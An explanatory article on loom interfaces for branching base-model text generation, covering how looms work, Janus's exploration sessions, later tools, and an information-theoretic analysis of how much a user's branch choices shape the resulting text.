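# Loom interfaces and the hands-on exploration of base language models

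## What is a base model, and why did people explore them by hand?

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT start out as base models, and their makers then train them further to answer questions, follow instructions and keep a consistent manner. From 2020, a small online community chose to work with models that had not had this further training. They spent long, open-ended sessions with them, mostly through looms, programs that show many possible continuations of a text as a branching tree and let a person pick the branch to extend. The best known of these explorers, a pseudonymous writer called Janus, reported that characters in the texts often noticed that some kind of machine was writing them, and now and then made a good guess at which kind. It is hard to tell how much of this came from the models and how much from the people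 choosing the branches.

### One token at a time

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Given any stretch of text, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. During training, it does this over an enormous quantity of writing, much of it from the internet, and the training program keeps adjusting the model to give the actual next token a higher probability. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. The model lowers its penalty by matching whatever kind of document it is given, even a bad one. Nothing in the procedure rewards truth, helpfulness or good prose.

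To write new text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. Suppose the text so far is "The keeper climbed the stairs and found the lamp", and suppose, to keep the sums small, that only three tokens can follow: "lit" with a probability of 50%, "broken" with 30% and "gone" with 20%. (The numbers are invented. A real model spreads its probability over thousands of candidates.)

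The user can flatten or sharpen the odds before the draw with a setting called temperature, T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

p_i(T) = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| lit | 65.8% | 50% | 41.5% |
| broken | 23.7% | 30% | 32.2% |
| gone | 10.5% | 20% | 26.3% |

As T approaches zero, the draw always yields "lit". If the program continues from two different draws, one continuation might read "lit, just as he had left it. He wiped the glass and went down to write up the log." The other might read "gone. In the dust where it had stood were the prints of bare feet." The two differ at first by a single token, but the model computes every later probability with that token in the text, so the first draw leads to a quiet working day and the second to a ghost story.

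The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Twenty tokens in a row at 50% each have a combined probability of about one in a million, so two runs from the same prompt almost never stay identical for long. *Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) centres on this divergence and describes such models as "multiverse generators".

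### The same question, before and after

An assistant asked "What is the capital of Australia?" will answer "Canberra". A base model treats the same line as the opening of a document, and many kinds of document open that way. The next line may well be "What is the capital of Canada?", because the text looks like a quiz sheet. It may also be a list of four options, or a forum reply that confidently gives the wrong answer, Sydney. The 2023 essay *Cyborgism*, by Nicholas Kees with contributions from Janus, points out that the best possible answer is only a small fraction of the ways a document that opens with a question can continue.

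The model may still be able to supply the fact, but the user has to write the beginning of a document that would most likely continue with the answer. "The capital of Australia is" usually works. Janus found that GPT-3 sorted lists of numbers better when the prompt looked like a tutorial on Python's sorting function than when it only stated the task. But a prompt full of typos tends to get a careless continuation, because text with errors mostly comes from careless writers.

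Post-training, the later stage that turns a base model into an assistant, uses example answers, human ratings or reinforcement learning to make one kind of continuation far more likely than the rest. *Janus' GPT Wrangling*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten written when OpenAI's InstructGPT was new, compared InstructGPT with an older GPT-3 on the same prompts. Given the opening "Here is the answer to the question of whether God exists", the older model produced something like an average Facebook comment on theology. InstructGPT was generally efficient and to the point, and the post calls it boring. Asked to pick a random number, the older model sometimes succeeded and otherwise failed in a different way each time, while InstructGPT nearly always answered 63. Both ran at the same temperature, so the sampling setting cannot explain the difference. The post used a handful of prompts picked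 to entertain readers, which show what kind of difference post-training makes but not how large it is. Explorers later called this loss of variety "mode collapse".

### The explorers and their reasons

Janus discovered GPT-3 through an old school friend in the summer of 2020 and first used it in AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. The game, made by the company Latitude, had more than a million players in February 2020, when it still ran on the older GPT-2. Latitude had early access to GPT-3, and players could pay $10 a month for Dragon, the version built on it, according to Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020). One player used Dragon to make a novel whose title page says "Directed by Emily Bellavia, written by 'Dragon'". Explorers would come to see their own role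 similarly, as directing what the model wrote.

Janus spent hundreds of hours with GPT-3, at first in the game AI Dungeon and later through OpenAI's API, which lets a user's program send text to the model. AI Dungeon kept only one history for each adventure. A player could retry a passage, but had to duplicate the whole adventure to keep both versions. According to the post that introduced the original Loom program, quoted in *Multiverse Writing*, this lack of support for branching was the game's main gap for anyone using it to write longer work.

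The same year, Janus appeared on the Discord server of EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to build open counterparts to GPT-3. The date comes from *Janus*, a page on the community's wiki, which also lists Janus as an administrator at EleutherAI, a founder of the alignment company Conjecture and a 2023 mentor at SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. The page calls Janus "quasi-fictional" and is at least half a joke, so its list of roles may be unreliable; *Janus' GPT Wrangling* says only that Janus worked at Conjecture. The link between EleutherAI and Conjecture is more certain, since Connor Leahy helped to found both. *Cyborgism* credits him with coining its title, which names a proposal to speed up alignment research by having people steer base models closely. The circle that formed around the idea kept a wiki and talked mostly on Discord. It was small, and its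 members shared tools, prompts and a vocabulary, so when several of them reported the same behaviour, their reports were not independent.

The explorers' first reason for preferring base models to assistants was variety. *Cyborgism* argues that the maker of a mass-market product has to improve the worst outputs, whereas someone looking for ideas cares about the best ones, even if they are rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that readers score passages out of ten and the scores follow bell curves. A base model's passages average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and an assistant's average 6.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If a person draws one passage from each, the assistant's usually scores higher. But if they draw ten from each and keep the best, the base model's best averages about 8.1 and the assistant's about 7.3. The base model's advantage exists only for someone who will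 read all ten passages and can recognise the good one. On a task with one right answer, a wide spread mostly means more mistakes.

They also wanted a model without a fixed character. An assistant's makers choose its persona in advance, and everything the user gets from the model comes through that persona. A base model can continue a physics lecture, a quarrel between two gods or a chat among twenty strangers, and can reason from a false premise without stopping to correct it. *Cyborgism* acknowledges the drawbacks. Base models lose track of long documents and get stuck in loops, and a mistake in the text makes further mistakes more likely because it is evidence that the text is of a kind that contains them. The essay proposes that the human user provide the direction the model lacks.

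I think taste mattered as well as argument.

 Janus also wrote fiction with GPT-3 and plainly enjoyed its stranger productions, the dreamlike and incoherent ones among them.

### Was the first model really a base model?

The earliest reports come from AI Dungeon, whose Dragon model was not plain GPT-3. *AI Dungeon: Dragon Model Upgrade*, the announcement by the game's company, Latitude, mentions "fine-tuning on AI Dungeon data", which means further training on a narrower set of texts. On 2 August 2020, after seeing people use the game to test GPT-3, its creator, Nick Walton, posted an explanation as nickwalton00 (2020). He wrote that the company had fine-tuned the model on text adventures, disabled certain tokens, trimmed the ends of outputs and passed only about the last 1,000 tokens of the story to the model. When a player started a game from a custom prompt, GPT-2 wrote the first addition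 to it, to deter people from using the game as a back door to OpenAI's API. Walton called the result "not necessarily representative of GPT-3".

Text adventures address a "you" inside an invented world that a narrator controls, so they are more likely than a newspaper article to lead to a character discovering that the world is a program. Dragon's extra training on such stories plausibly made that discovery more common. The thousand-token limit also affects the reports, because a player could remember hundreds of turns while the model received only the last few pages. Dragon was still closer to a base model than to an assistant, since its extra training taught it a genre rather than a helpful manner. But an observation from Dragon alone is weak evidence about GPT-3. Stories that Janus later wrote with Loom, through the API, do not have this particular problem.

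### Who could use which model

The API let outsiders check much more than the game did. A user of davinci, the largest GPT-3 base model, controlled the exact prompt and the temperature, could run the same prompt a hundred times and count the results, and could request the probabilities of the likeliest tokens at each step. *Janus' GPT Wrangling* used such probabilities to report that InstructGPT gave 63 a probability of 36%. Access was still at OpenAI's discretion at first, and Reynolds and McDonell thank the company for theirs. Nobody outside the company could inspect the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) or search its training data to see whether a striking passage was a copy.

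Explorers next took up code-davinci-002, the base model of the GPT-3.5 series, which OpenAI offered as a tool for completing computer code. It also wrote prose and verse, and a book of its poems, *I Am Code*, came out in August 2023. By then OpenAI had restricted the model to approved researchers, and in January 2024 the company shut down the original davinci. Outsiders can still read transcripts from both models, but they can no longer rerun the prompts to see how often similar text appears.

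Outside checking nearly stopped with GPT-4-base, the base model for GPT-4, because OpenAI gave very few people access. Janus was one of them, and some others used the model through those who had access. When Janus first wrote down impressions of the model, OpenAI had not yet given permission to share its outputs, so readers could neither repeat the observations nor judge how well the descriptions fitted the texts.

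Open-weight base models, whose makers publish the weights for anyone to download, changed this. Meta released a base version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters in July 2024, and by the end of 2025 the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had published large base models too. Anyone with the weights can generate thousands of continuations without a person choosing among them, read the probability of every token and study the model's internal workings, and no company can retire their copy. The practical limit is hardware. At one byte per parameter, the 405-billion-parameter Llama takes up 405 gigabytes, which fits on a single server with eight 80-gigabyte chips, but retraining it in full needs about 16 bytes per parameter and around a hundred such chips. To trace where a sentence came from, an outsider also needs the training data, which the Allen Institute for AI published with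 its smaller Olmo models.

OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access to their models' weights, which they say helps to prevent misuse. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, which reopened for applications in February 2025, offers credits for using the company's products through the API. In July 2026 OpenAI also offered 100,000 academics free use of ChatGPT, but Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) notes that this does not meet a central request from people who study AI itself, for model weights and training data. Outsiders can therefore test the explorers' claims on Meta's or DeepSeek's base models, but for GPT-4-base they still have to rely on the few people who used it.

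## How does a loom work, and what happens in a session?

A loom keeps every continuation the model produces, including those the user doesn't choose, and organizes them into a tree. Each node holds a stretch of text, from a single word to several paragraphs. The root holds the opening. Every other node has a parent, which holds the text just before it, and a node can have any number of children, which are alternative continuations. Loom's *glossary / ontology* compares such a tree to a choose-your-own-adventure story, where each path is a different playthrough.

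For the story about the lighthouse keeper, the root would hold "The keeper climbed the stairs and found the lamp". One child would hold the quiet working day that starts with "lit", and another the ghost story that starts with "gone". If the user asks for more of the ghost story, the program follows the parents from that node up to the root, joins the pieces in order and sends the result to the model as a prompt. *loom trees* describes a program called OpenLoom and includes code that does this with a short Python loop. The quiet working day is not an ancestor of the ghost story, so none of its text reaches the model, and the two stories can contradict each other without harm.

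The tree also saves a lot of copying. Suppose a user asks for four continuations of 100 tokens, extends one of them, and does this ten times. The tree then holds 4,000 tokens of generated text and has 31 endings. Storing each ending as a complete document would take 17,500 tokens, most of them duplicates.

An appendix to *Cyborgism* describes how Janus first saved alternative paths from AI Dungeon as linked Google documents. These multiplied too quickly, so Janus began copying outputs into a branching diagram in a drawing program, but resuming an old branch meant copying text from several places. Janus then wrote a web app that ran many AI Dungeon games at once through automated browsers and showed up to a dozen continuations side by side, instead of one retry every 15 seconds. The stories improved so much around then that Janus almost believed the company had switched to a stronger model,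 though it had not. Janus built Loom after getting access to GPT-3 through the API.

### What the user can do to the tree

The code for Loom is public under the account name socketteer. In the description of *loom*, socketteer warns that the program is experimental, unstable and poorly documented. Most of Loom's operations have a single key or a short key combination, since a user may perform them hundreds of times in a session.

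| Operation | Effect on the tree |
|---|---|
| Generate | Requests N continuations of the current path and attaches them as children |
| Move | Goes to the parent, a child, a sibling or the next bookmark |
| Edit | Changes a node's text, or saves the changed version as a new sibling |
| Split | Cuts a node in two, so that the second part becomes a child of the first |
| Merge | Joins a node to its parent or its children |
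| Bookmark | Marks a node so that the user can find it again |

Splitting matters because a continuation often starts well and then goes wrong, say after 60 of its 100 tokens. The user can cut it there and generate new children from the good opening. The original ending stays in the tree as another child of that opening.

Loom can also work on single tokens. The user selects a token, steps through its alternatives and swaps one in. Changing "lit" to "gone" this way is an edit, but the replacement still comes from the model's list of candidates.

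Long branches exceed the model's input limit, which for davinci was about 2,000 tokens, or roughly five printed pages. To keep facts from earlier pages available to the model, Loom has a "hidden memory" of text that is added to the prompt but not shown in the story. The user can change the memory at each node, so a character can be alive in one branch's memory and dead in another's.

### Reading, mapping and measuring

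In the reading view, Loom shows the current path as continuous prose, with a small tree beside it for navigation. The tree view shows the nodes and their connections, and the user can collapse whole branches, edit nodes in place or attach a node to a different parent. Reynolds and McDonell also describe "hoisting", which treats a chosen node as a temporary root, so that someone deep in a large tree sees only that node and the branches below it. They also allow a node to have several parents, for stories in which different events lead to the same later scene.

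Neither view shows the probability the model gave each piece of text. Loom can colour the tokens of a passage by probability, which shows which tokens were nearly certain and where sampling could easily have produced a different one. A separate display, called the block multiverse, shows the probabilities of the tokens that might come next.

The block multiverse draws each possible next token as a block whose height represents its probability. In the keeper's story, "lit" takes up half of the first column, "broken" 30% and "gone" 20%. The next column divides each block among the tokens that could follow it. If a full stop follows "gone" with a probability of 60% and a comma with 40%, their blocks take up 12% and 8% of the total height. When the user clicks on "gone", that block expands to fill the display, and its two successors take up 60% and 40%. Loom's term for this step is "renormalizing".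 Each path's probability is divided by that of the chosen block, so the full stop's becomes 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.60.

The user can also type in a real continuation, such as the next line of a published poem, and the display colours its path black. A thick black path means the model gave the actual line a high probability. The block multiverse works only over short distances, because five alternatives at each step produce 15,625 paths after six tokens. It is useful for choosing a word, but the tree view is better for choosing a plot.

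### Where to branch

A person can choose the branch points by eye, but a program that grows a tree unattended needs a rule. The simplest is to branch at fixed intervals, for example into three every 20 tokens. Reynolds and McDonell propose an adaptive rule instead. At a given position, the program draws distinct tokens until the sum of their probabilities reaches a threshold θ:

Σ_{i in S} p_i ≥ θ

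S is the set of tokens drawn so far, and each one starts a branch. When the model is nearly certain of the next token, one token is enough to reach the threshold, and the text continues without branching. Otherwise, the program has to draw several.

The table compares a sharp distribution with a flat one. The figures for "Once upon a" are invented. The others come from *First Cloth* (2026), a page about the first tree in a new loom called coloom. The prompt was "The two of them sat at the loom, human and machine," and the model was GPT-4-base. The page lists probabilities as natural logarithms, and taking the exponential converts them to percentages (e^−1.88 is 15.3%).

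| Rank | After "Once upon a" | Running total | After "human and machine," | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | time, 97% | 97% | working, 15.3% | 15.3% |
| 2 | midnight, 1% | 98% | and, 9.2% | 24.4% |
| 3 | summer, 0.5% | 98.5% | weaving, 5.6% | 30.0% |
| 4 | hill, 0.2% | 98.7% | the, 3.5% | 33.5% |
| 5 | dream, 0.1% | 98.8% | their, 2.8% | 36.3% |

With θ at 35%, the program almost always reaches the threshold with its first token after "Once upon a", by drawing "time", and moves on. After "human and machine," it needs at least five tokens, and usually more, because nearly two thirds of the probability lies outside the five most likely tokens.

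A program that branches at fixed intervals ignores this difference. If a scheduled fork falls after "Once upon a", three independent draws will all be "time" in 91% of cases, so the fork usually adds nothing. If the flat position falls between two scheduled forks, the program draws one token there and never returns to try the others. In the coloom tree, the branch that begins with "working" became a romance between a woman and a machine. Another branch, beginning with "as" (probability 2.3%), became a story about a boy whose loom grows into a computer while an old woman becomes more distant. A single draw at this position would have produced at most one of these stories.

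Under this rule, a threshold θ of 90% after "human and machine," would require at least 25 branches and probably hundreds, so the user has to keep θ low or set a maximum number of branches. Uncertainty about a token is also a poor measure of how much the choice matters. The model may split its probability between "large" and "big" in a sentence where either would do, yet give a witness's "yes" a very high probability where an unlikely "no" would change the whole plot. Branches shown side by side also look equally likely, although GPT-4-base gave "working" nearly seven times the probability of "as".

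### A session by Janus's account

Janus describes the core of the method as "manual iterative rejection sampling". In statistics, rejection sampling means drawing from a source that is easy to sample and discarding every draw that fails a test. The remaining draws follow a different distribution from the source. In a loom session, the test is whether the user likes the passage.

A session starts from a premise. To work on an idea about AI alignment, Janus would put it into a story, a comment thread, an instruction manual or a collection of quotations. The opening could also come from an earlier session, since any point in an old tree can serve as a new prompt. Janus then generated continuations until one was good enough, which took fewer than five on average but sometimes more than 100, according to the appendix to *Cyborgism*.

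After choosing a continuation, Janus read on to the next place where the text could usefully change direction, usually no more than a paragraph away, and generated again. Checking this often saves a lot of work. Suppose that one paragraph in five is acceptable and that each paragraph's chances are independent. Generating whole ten-paragraph texts until one had no bad paragraphs would take about 9.8 million attempts on average. Checking each paragraph before continuing would take about 50 paragraphs in all. In practice, the chances are not independent, because a bad paragraph tends to lead to more bad ones, which is another reason to catch it early.

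Janus wrote little of the text. The additions were mostly fragments, such as a single word or the first half of a sentence, placed within the model's text rather than written as separate questions or commands. This was partly because Janus often worked in voices that were hard to imitate by hand, and a clumsy sentence would have made the model's continuation worse. Choosing among continuations changed the story's direction without that risk. For example, a user who wants the keeper to leave the lighthouse can wait for a branch in which he picks up his coat.

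Janus sometimes set out to produce a finished text, but almost always expected the purpose to shift and divide as the tree grew. The largest connected tree was about 10,000 pages long, and its longest branch was about 300 pages, or 3% of the tree.

These figures are Janus's own estimates, published in 2023 about a way of working that went back to 2020. Janus used GPT-3 intensively for only about six months. Nobody has published a count of continuations per choice, although the saved trees would allow one, so the average of less than five is only Janus's impression. Casual and careful sessions may also differ widely.

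The work became easier with GPT-4-base. In notes on a first substantial session with the model, Janus reports generating four 100-token continuations at each step and almost always finding one worth extending. The opening prompt combined a set of instructions with a text Janus already had, under headings that explained how the two were related, and Janus had to add a paragraph to point the model in a good direction. After that, Janus intervened only a couple of times, and briefly, because the aim was to see how far the text could get just by choosing among continuations.

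Often all four continuations made sense, so Janus chose mainly by where each one took the text. Janus also frequently cut a continuation partway through, where it began to fall short of its potential. A cut halfway through would keep 50 of the 400 tokens generated, or one eighth. Much of the discarded text was good, and Janus bookmarked more than half of the rejected continuations and cut-off endings. The finished piece also strayed from the plan, mostly because the model kept producing poetic passages that Janus could not resist.

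### Five users and a warning

In a paper for a workshop at the 2021 ACM conference on intelligent user interfaces, Reynolds and McDonell mainly offer a way of thinking about language models, with Loom as the working example. A fiction writer imagines several ways a scene could go and commits to one. A reader also keeps guessing what may come next, which is why a twist can surprise. Reynolds and McDonell treat a language model as a machine for producing such possible futures, and propose interfaces that connect it to the user's imagination.

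The image of a multiverse is attractive partly because the branches are stories. A chess engine also searches a tree of possible futures and could be described in the same terms, but a list of chess moves doesn't make people think of worlds. The comparison with imagination is therefore more useful for designing software than as evidence that a model and a novelist work alike. The design only requires that the model can continue the same text in many readable ways and that a person can tell which are worth pursuing.

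The paper's evidence that Loom helps writers is thin. Five early users tested it, and three reported a new creative freedom. The test didn't compare Loom with a plain text box, and no outside readers judged the results. People who agree to test an experimental writing program are also likely to enjoy it. The test supports the claim that some writers find a tree of continuations liberating, but it doesn't show whether they write better with one.

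Reynolds and McDonell also warn that because generating text is so easy, users can become passive. A person who presses a key and gets four readable paragraphs has little reason to write a fifth, or to ask whether the story is going anywhere. Janus's method carries a similar risk because it involves so little writing, but users can still be active in how they read. Although the model may write every word in either case, a user who rejects 20 continuations because none has the right tone is working harder than one who mostly watches and keeps the first acceptable continuation.

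### A tree for inspecting the model

Academic researchers have also built tree interfaces for a different purpose. *generAItor* (Spinner, Kehlbeck and colleagues, 2024) displays a model's beam search, a common procedure for finding likely text. Beam search keeps a fixed number of candidate sequences, k. At each step, it extends them and keeps the k most probable results. Most programs show only the winning sequence, but generAItor draws the tree of candidates, marks each branch with its probability and highlights the winner. It also colours branches by sentiment and marks repeating loops with dotted lines.

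The keeper's story shows how this differs from Loom. With k set to 2, the search keeps "lit" and "broken" after the first step and drops "gone", so the ghost story never gets a second sentence. Loom draws at random, and a user who asks for five continuations has a 67% chance of getting at least one that starts with "gone". Beam search serves someone who wants to know what the model considers most likely, while random sampling serves someone who wants to be surprised. (generAItor can add randomness too, through its temperature setting.)

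generAItor shares many of Loom's operations. A user can edit a node, delete a branch or generate from any point. In one demonstration, GPT-2 gets stuck in a loop and the user escapes by choosing another branch, much as a Loom user would. But Spinner and colleagues wrote for linguists as well as curious amateurs, and they emphasized comparison more. A linguist can change one name in the prompt, place the two trees side by side and look for bias in the differences. Unlike Loom, the program can also retrain the model on a sequence the user approves, so a choice in one session changes the probabilities in the next.

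Spinner and colleagues tested generAItor with case studies on gender bias, a qualitative user study and measurements of how well the model adapts to a few examples. This evaluation was broader than the one Loom received, but it provides little evidence about long creative sessions, because generAItor's trees grow one word at a time and the demonstrations use short passages. The paper's review of interactive writing tools discusses several academic systems but not Loom, and the two lines of work seem to have had little contact.

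### Later looms

Janus's program required a Python installation and took some patience to use. In February 2023, cosmicoptima (2023) began *loom(sidian)*, a version for the note-taking program Obsidian, to make Loom easier to use and extend. The user places the cursor anywhere in a note and presses Ctrl+Space, and the plugin generates a set number of children from that point. It could request text from several companies' models, and from code-davinci-002 through a separate relay program. The plugin's listing (celeste, 2023, *Loom*) gives a release date of 3 May 2023 and records 59 versions and 6,302 downloads. One person can download a plugin several times, so the number of regular users is probably much smaller.

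Other programmers have since written more looms, including Anansi and Tapestry Loom. *textile* (deepfates) explains the appeal of looms by comparing them with chat programs, which sample one answer and hide the rest. *logitloom* (vgel, 2025) returns to the finer scale of the block multiverse and maps possible continuations token by token. It works with assistants as well as base models, so a user can compare the same fork before and after post-training. The original Loom now comes with instructions for running a small Llama 3 base model on the user's own computer.

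coloom, from June 2026, adds a record of who wrote what. A developer named Clément planned it with one Claude model, Anthropic's assistant, and another built the part that handles the tree and the requests to models. The tree in *First Cloth* has only four nodes. A human wrote the opening line, GPT-4-base wrote the two branches, and Claude added "(and so it goes)" to the romance. The saved file names the author of each node and keeps the probability of each token, along with the alternatives the model might have produced.

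A transcript of the romance alone would look like one continuous text. The file shows that a person supplied the loom, the human and the machine, that the model's most likely next word led to the love story, and that there was a second continuation. But it does not record why someone preferred one branch, and it covers only what the user kept. Two earlier test runs had produced other trees, but each time the next run deleted the file. Only a few sentences from those trees survive, because someone had quoted them while checking that the program worked.

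## How much does choosing branches shape the text?

A loom user can produce a long text without writing any of it, so the user's whole contribution may be choosing branches. Information theory measures such choices in bits, with one bit for a choice between two equally likely options. Recording which of four continuations a user picked takes two bits, and recording a pick from N takes log2 N bits.

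This number is only a ceiling on the user's influence. Someone who picks by rolling a die also makes a two-bit choice each time, but the resulting texts are no different on average from texts that nobody selected. To measure influence, one has to compare how likely each continuation is with and without the user. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ_y q(y) log( q(y) / p(y) )

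Here p(y) is the model's probability for the continuation y, and q(y) is the probability that the user keeps y. The ratio q(y)/p(y) is how many times more likely the user's choice makes y, and D is the average of the logarithm of this ratio, weighted by q(y). D is in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

### Picking the best of four

Suppose the user scores continuations by a fixed standard and always keeps the highest of N. Let u be the share of the model's continuations that score below a given one, so that u runs from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. An unselected draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. The highest of N draws lands below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N, so its density at u is N·u^(N−1). With N = 4, a continuation at the very top becomes four times likelier than before, one at the 90th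 percentile 2.9 times likelier, and one at the median half as likely. Averaging the logarithm gives

D = ∫₀¹ N u^(N−1) ln( N u^(N−1) ) du = ln N − (N−1)/N

For N = 4 this is 1.386 − 0.75 = 0.64 nats, or 0.92 bits, less than half the ceiling of two bits. Only a continuation at the very top of the ranking becomes a full four times as likely, and the best of four usually ranks somewhat below that.

| Continuations seen | Ceiling, log2 N (bits) | Best of N (bits) | Chance of beating a fresh draw |
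|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 67% |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.92 | 80% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 2.02 | 91% |
| 100 | 6.64 | 5.22 | 99% |

Engineers use the same procedure, called best-of-n, to improve an assistant's answers, with a program scoring them. Many papers treated the formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The better output's probability can at most double, however many samples the user draws, so D never exceeds one bit, while the formula's value grows without limit.

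The formula is nearly exact when the same continuation rarely turns up twice. If no continuation has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2N(N−1)δ nats. For passages of 100 tokens, δ is usually tiny, and even if it were one in a million, the error for N = 4 would be below 0.00003 nats. For single words, the formula can be far off. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives the same bound in a different way and shows that for it to be exact, the possible outputs have to form a continuum, each with its own score.

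Janus, however, generated continuations until one was good enough. For that procedure, Beirami and colleagues give D = log(1/w), where w is the share of continuations that would pass. If one in four passes, the user reads four on average and moves the distribution by two bits, more than twice as far as by taking the best of four.

They also show how to estimate this from the number of draws alone. If the user accepts draw number M, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1) nats, or zero if M is 1. Accepting the fourth draw counts as 1.83 nats, or 2.6 bits. Someone with Janus's saved trees could roughly estimate the steering this way if the continuations came one at a time and the user's standard for accepting them stayed the same. But users change their minds and cut continuations short. Choosing one of four 100-token continuations and a place to cut it means choosing among 400 options, which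 can take 8.6 bits to record.

### How small choices add up

In an appendix, Beirami and colleagues prove that the bound adds up over successive choices, like those a user makes in a loom. Fifty choices, each among four continuations, shift the distribution by at most 46 bits, and the user sees 200 continuations along the way. To shift it that far by comparing finished texts, the user would have to pick the best of about 180 trillion.

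Forty-six bits is still very little compared with what random sampling contributes. If each token resolves one bit of uncertainty, as a coin flip does, fifty continuations of 100 tokens contain 5,000 bits, and the user has supplied less than 1% of them. Similarly, Janus writes in *Cyborgism* of being able to control any feature of a story, but only a limited number at once, and the system seemed to produce far more than Janus had put in.

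The effect of a few bits of selection depends on what the user selects for. Suppose that 1% of a model's continuations are self-referring, meaning that they describe the text as generated or its source as a language model, and that this rate stays the same at every step. A single unselected path of 50 steps then has a 39% chance (1 − 0.99^50) of containing at least one such passage. A user who views four continuations at each step sees 200, and the chance that at least one is self-referring is 87% (1 − 0.99^200).

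If the user follows the first self-referring continuation that appears, 87% of sessions will produce a text with a self-referring passage. A user who avoids such passages will get one only if all four continuations at some step are self-referring, which happens in about one session in two million. The model is the same in both cases, and the difference between the resulting texts is probably larger in practice, because one self-referring passage makes the next more likely.

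Choosing branches can also strengthen a quality that comes in degrees, such as how dreamlike the text is. Suppose each continuation shifts this quality by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After 25 steps without selection, the shifts mostly cancel, and their total has a standard deviation of 5. If the user always picks the most dreamlike of four continuations, the average shift is 1.03 per step, and the total comes to about 25.7. Fewer than one in seven million unselected paths would reach that total.

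No single choice in that session looks extreme, since a shift of 1.03 is only at about the 85th percentile of ordinary continuations. Each passage would seem normal to a reader who compared it with the one before. The effect comes from always pushing in the same direction and from choosing often, because reading more continuations at each step has quickly diminishing returns. Under mild conditions on how the scores are spread, Mroueh proves that the average gain in the selected quality can't exceed σ√(2D), where D is in nats and σ is the spread of the quality before selection. For the best of four on this bell curve, the limit is 1.13. If the user instead generated 100 complete texts of 25 steps and kept the most dreamlike, it would reach only about 12.5, and the user would have read 2,500 continuations instead of 100.

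The user may also push the text in a direction without meaning to. Suppose the user selects for interesting text, and interest correlates with self-reference at 0.3. The 25 steps then move self-reference by about 7.7 units, past the 93rd percentile of unselected paths, although the user never chose a passage for that reason. Janus's notes on GPT-4-base describe a similar effect. Text made with Loom tended to start describing itself even though Janus wasn't aiming for that. Janus thought that the passages likely to lead there were often also the more interesting and consistent ones, which made them the ones to keep.

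### What a published branch leaves out

Someone who reads only the finished branch can't tell how many continuations the user saw. A 50-step text could be an untouched first run or a selection from 5,000 continuations. The reader also can't see the rejected continuations, which are often better evidence about the model than the branch itself. For example, if the lighthouse keeper realises that a machine is writing him in all four continuations of a passage, the model was strongly inclined to take the story there, whereas if he does so in only one of 100, the user found that turn by searching.

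Readers can't see edits in the finished text either, and a single edited word can contribute more than several choices between branches. In the coloom tree, GPT-4-base gave the word "as" a probability of 2.3%. A user who inserted it by hand would contribute 5.4 bits, about as much as picking the best of four branches six times. The reader also has to guess what the user was selecting for. Forty-six bits of selection for a consistent plot produce a very different text from 46 bits of selection for characters who are suspicious of their world.

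Janus's *Language Ex Machina* shows how much a reader's judgement can depend on knowing how a text was selected and edited. It is an essay on language and machines that code-davinci-002 wrote in Loom, starting from little more than the heading "Natural Language as Executable Code". The introductory note, which readers could leave until after the essay, discloses the curation and "occasional small interventions and edits". It also says that Janus kept only text that made some kind of sense, and steered towards certain ideas about language models that Janus already had but had never seen in print. The note doesn't give the number of continuations or mark the edits.

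In the comments, Janus wrote that the essay's content was "very much due to me", although almost none of the words were. Most of the ideas were Janus's own or too similar to them to be a coincidence, though Janus had never stated them to the model. One admiring reader concluded that the human had been the main source of the essay's art. Another pointed to its invented quotations and dead links, called it slop and refused to accept that it was valuable just because Janus said so. Several readers had realized on their own that a model wrote the essay, one of them from a quotation that didn't sound like Feynman.

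A full record of the session would help show what the model can do, but it wouldn't settle the two sides' disagreement about whether the essay is any good. If Janus's account is right, the essay is good evidence that code-davinci-002 could put these ideas into words when they were only a few choices away, but poor evidence that it would arrive at them alone, because Janus was looking for them. Measuring how often a model does something unprompted requires runs in which nobody chooses branches.

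Readers asked for better records early on. One felt misled by a long GPT-3 dialogue because its author had often generated several replies and kept the best, which hid GPT-3's best-known weakness, its tendency to lose coherence. Commenters on *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, a forum post about selective reporting, suggested publishing some of the failed runs and measuring how reliably a prompting technique works.

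Another commenter proposed giving the user a budget in bits. The user may generate three paragraphs and then either keep one or go back a step, a choice among four options that uses two bits. Janus adopted at least part of the idea. According to one reader, Janus's stories usually came with a count of the bits of selection, at two bits for each paragraph chosen from four. Such a count indicates how much the user's choices could have shaped the text, but not what the user was selecting for.

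### Selection as the user's contribution

In *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop* (2025), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern uses the same arithmetic to recommend putting more choices into AI-generated work. Gwern argues that careless AI output is unsatisfying because it contains almost no information beyond a short, predictable prompt. Someone who types three words into an image generator and keeps the first result has added fewer than ten bits. Since the person no longer draws or writes, their work consists of choosing, and the result is worth looking at only if they have made enough choices.

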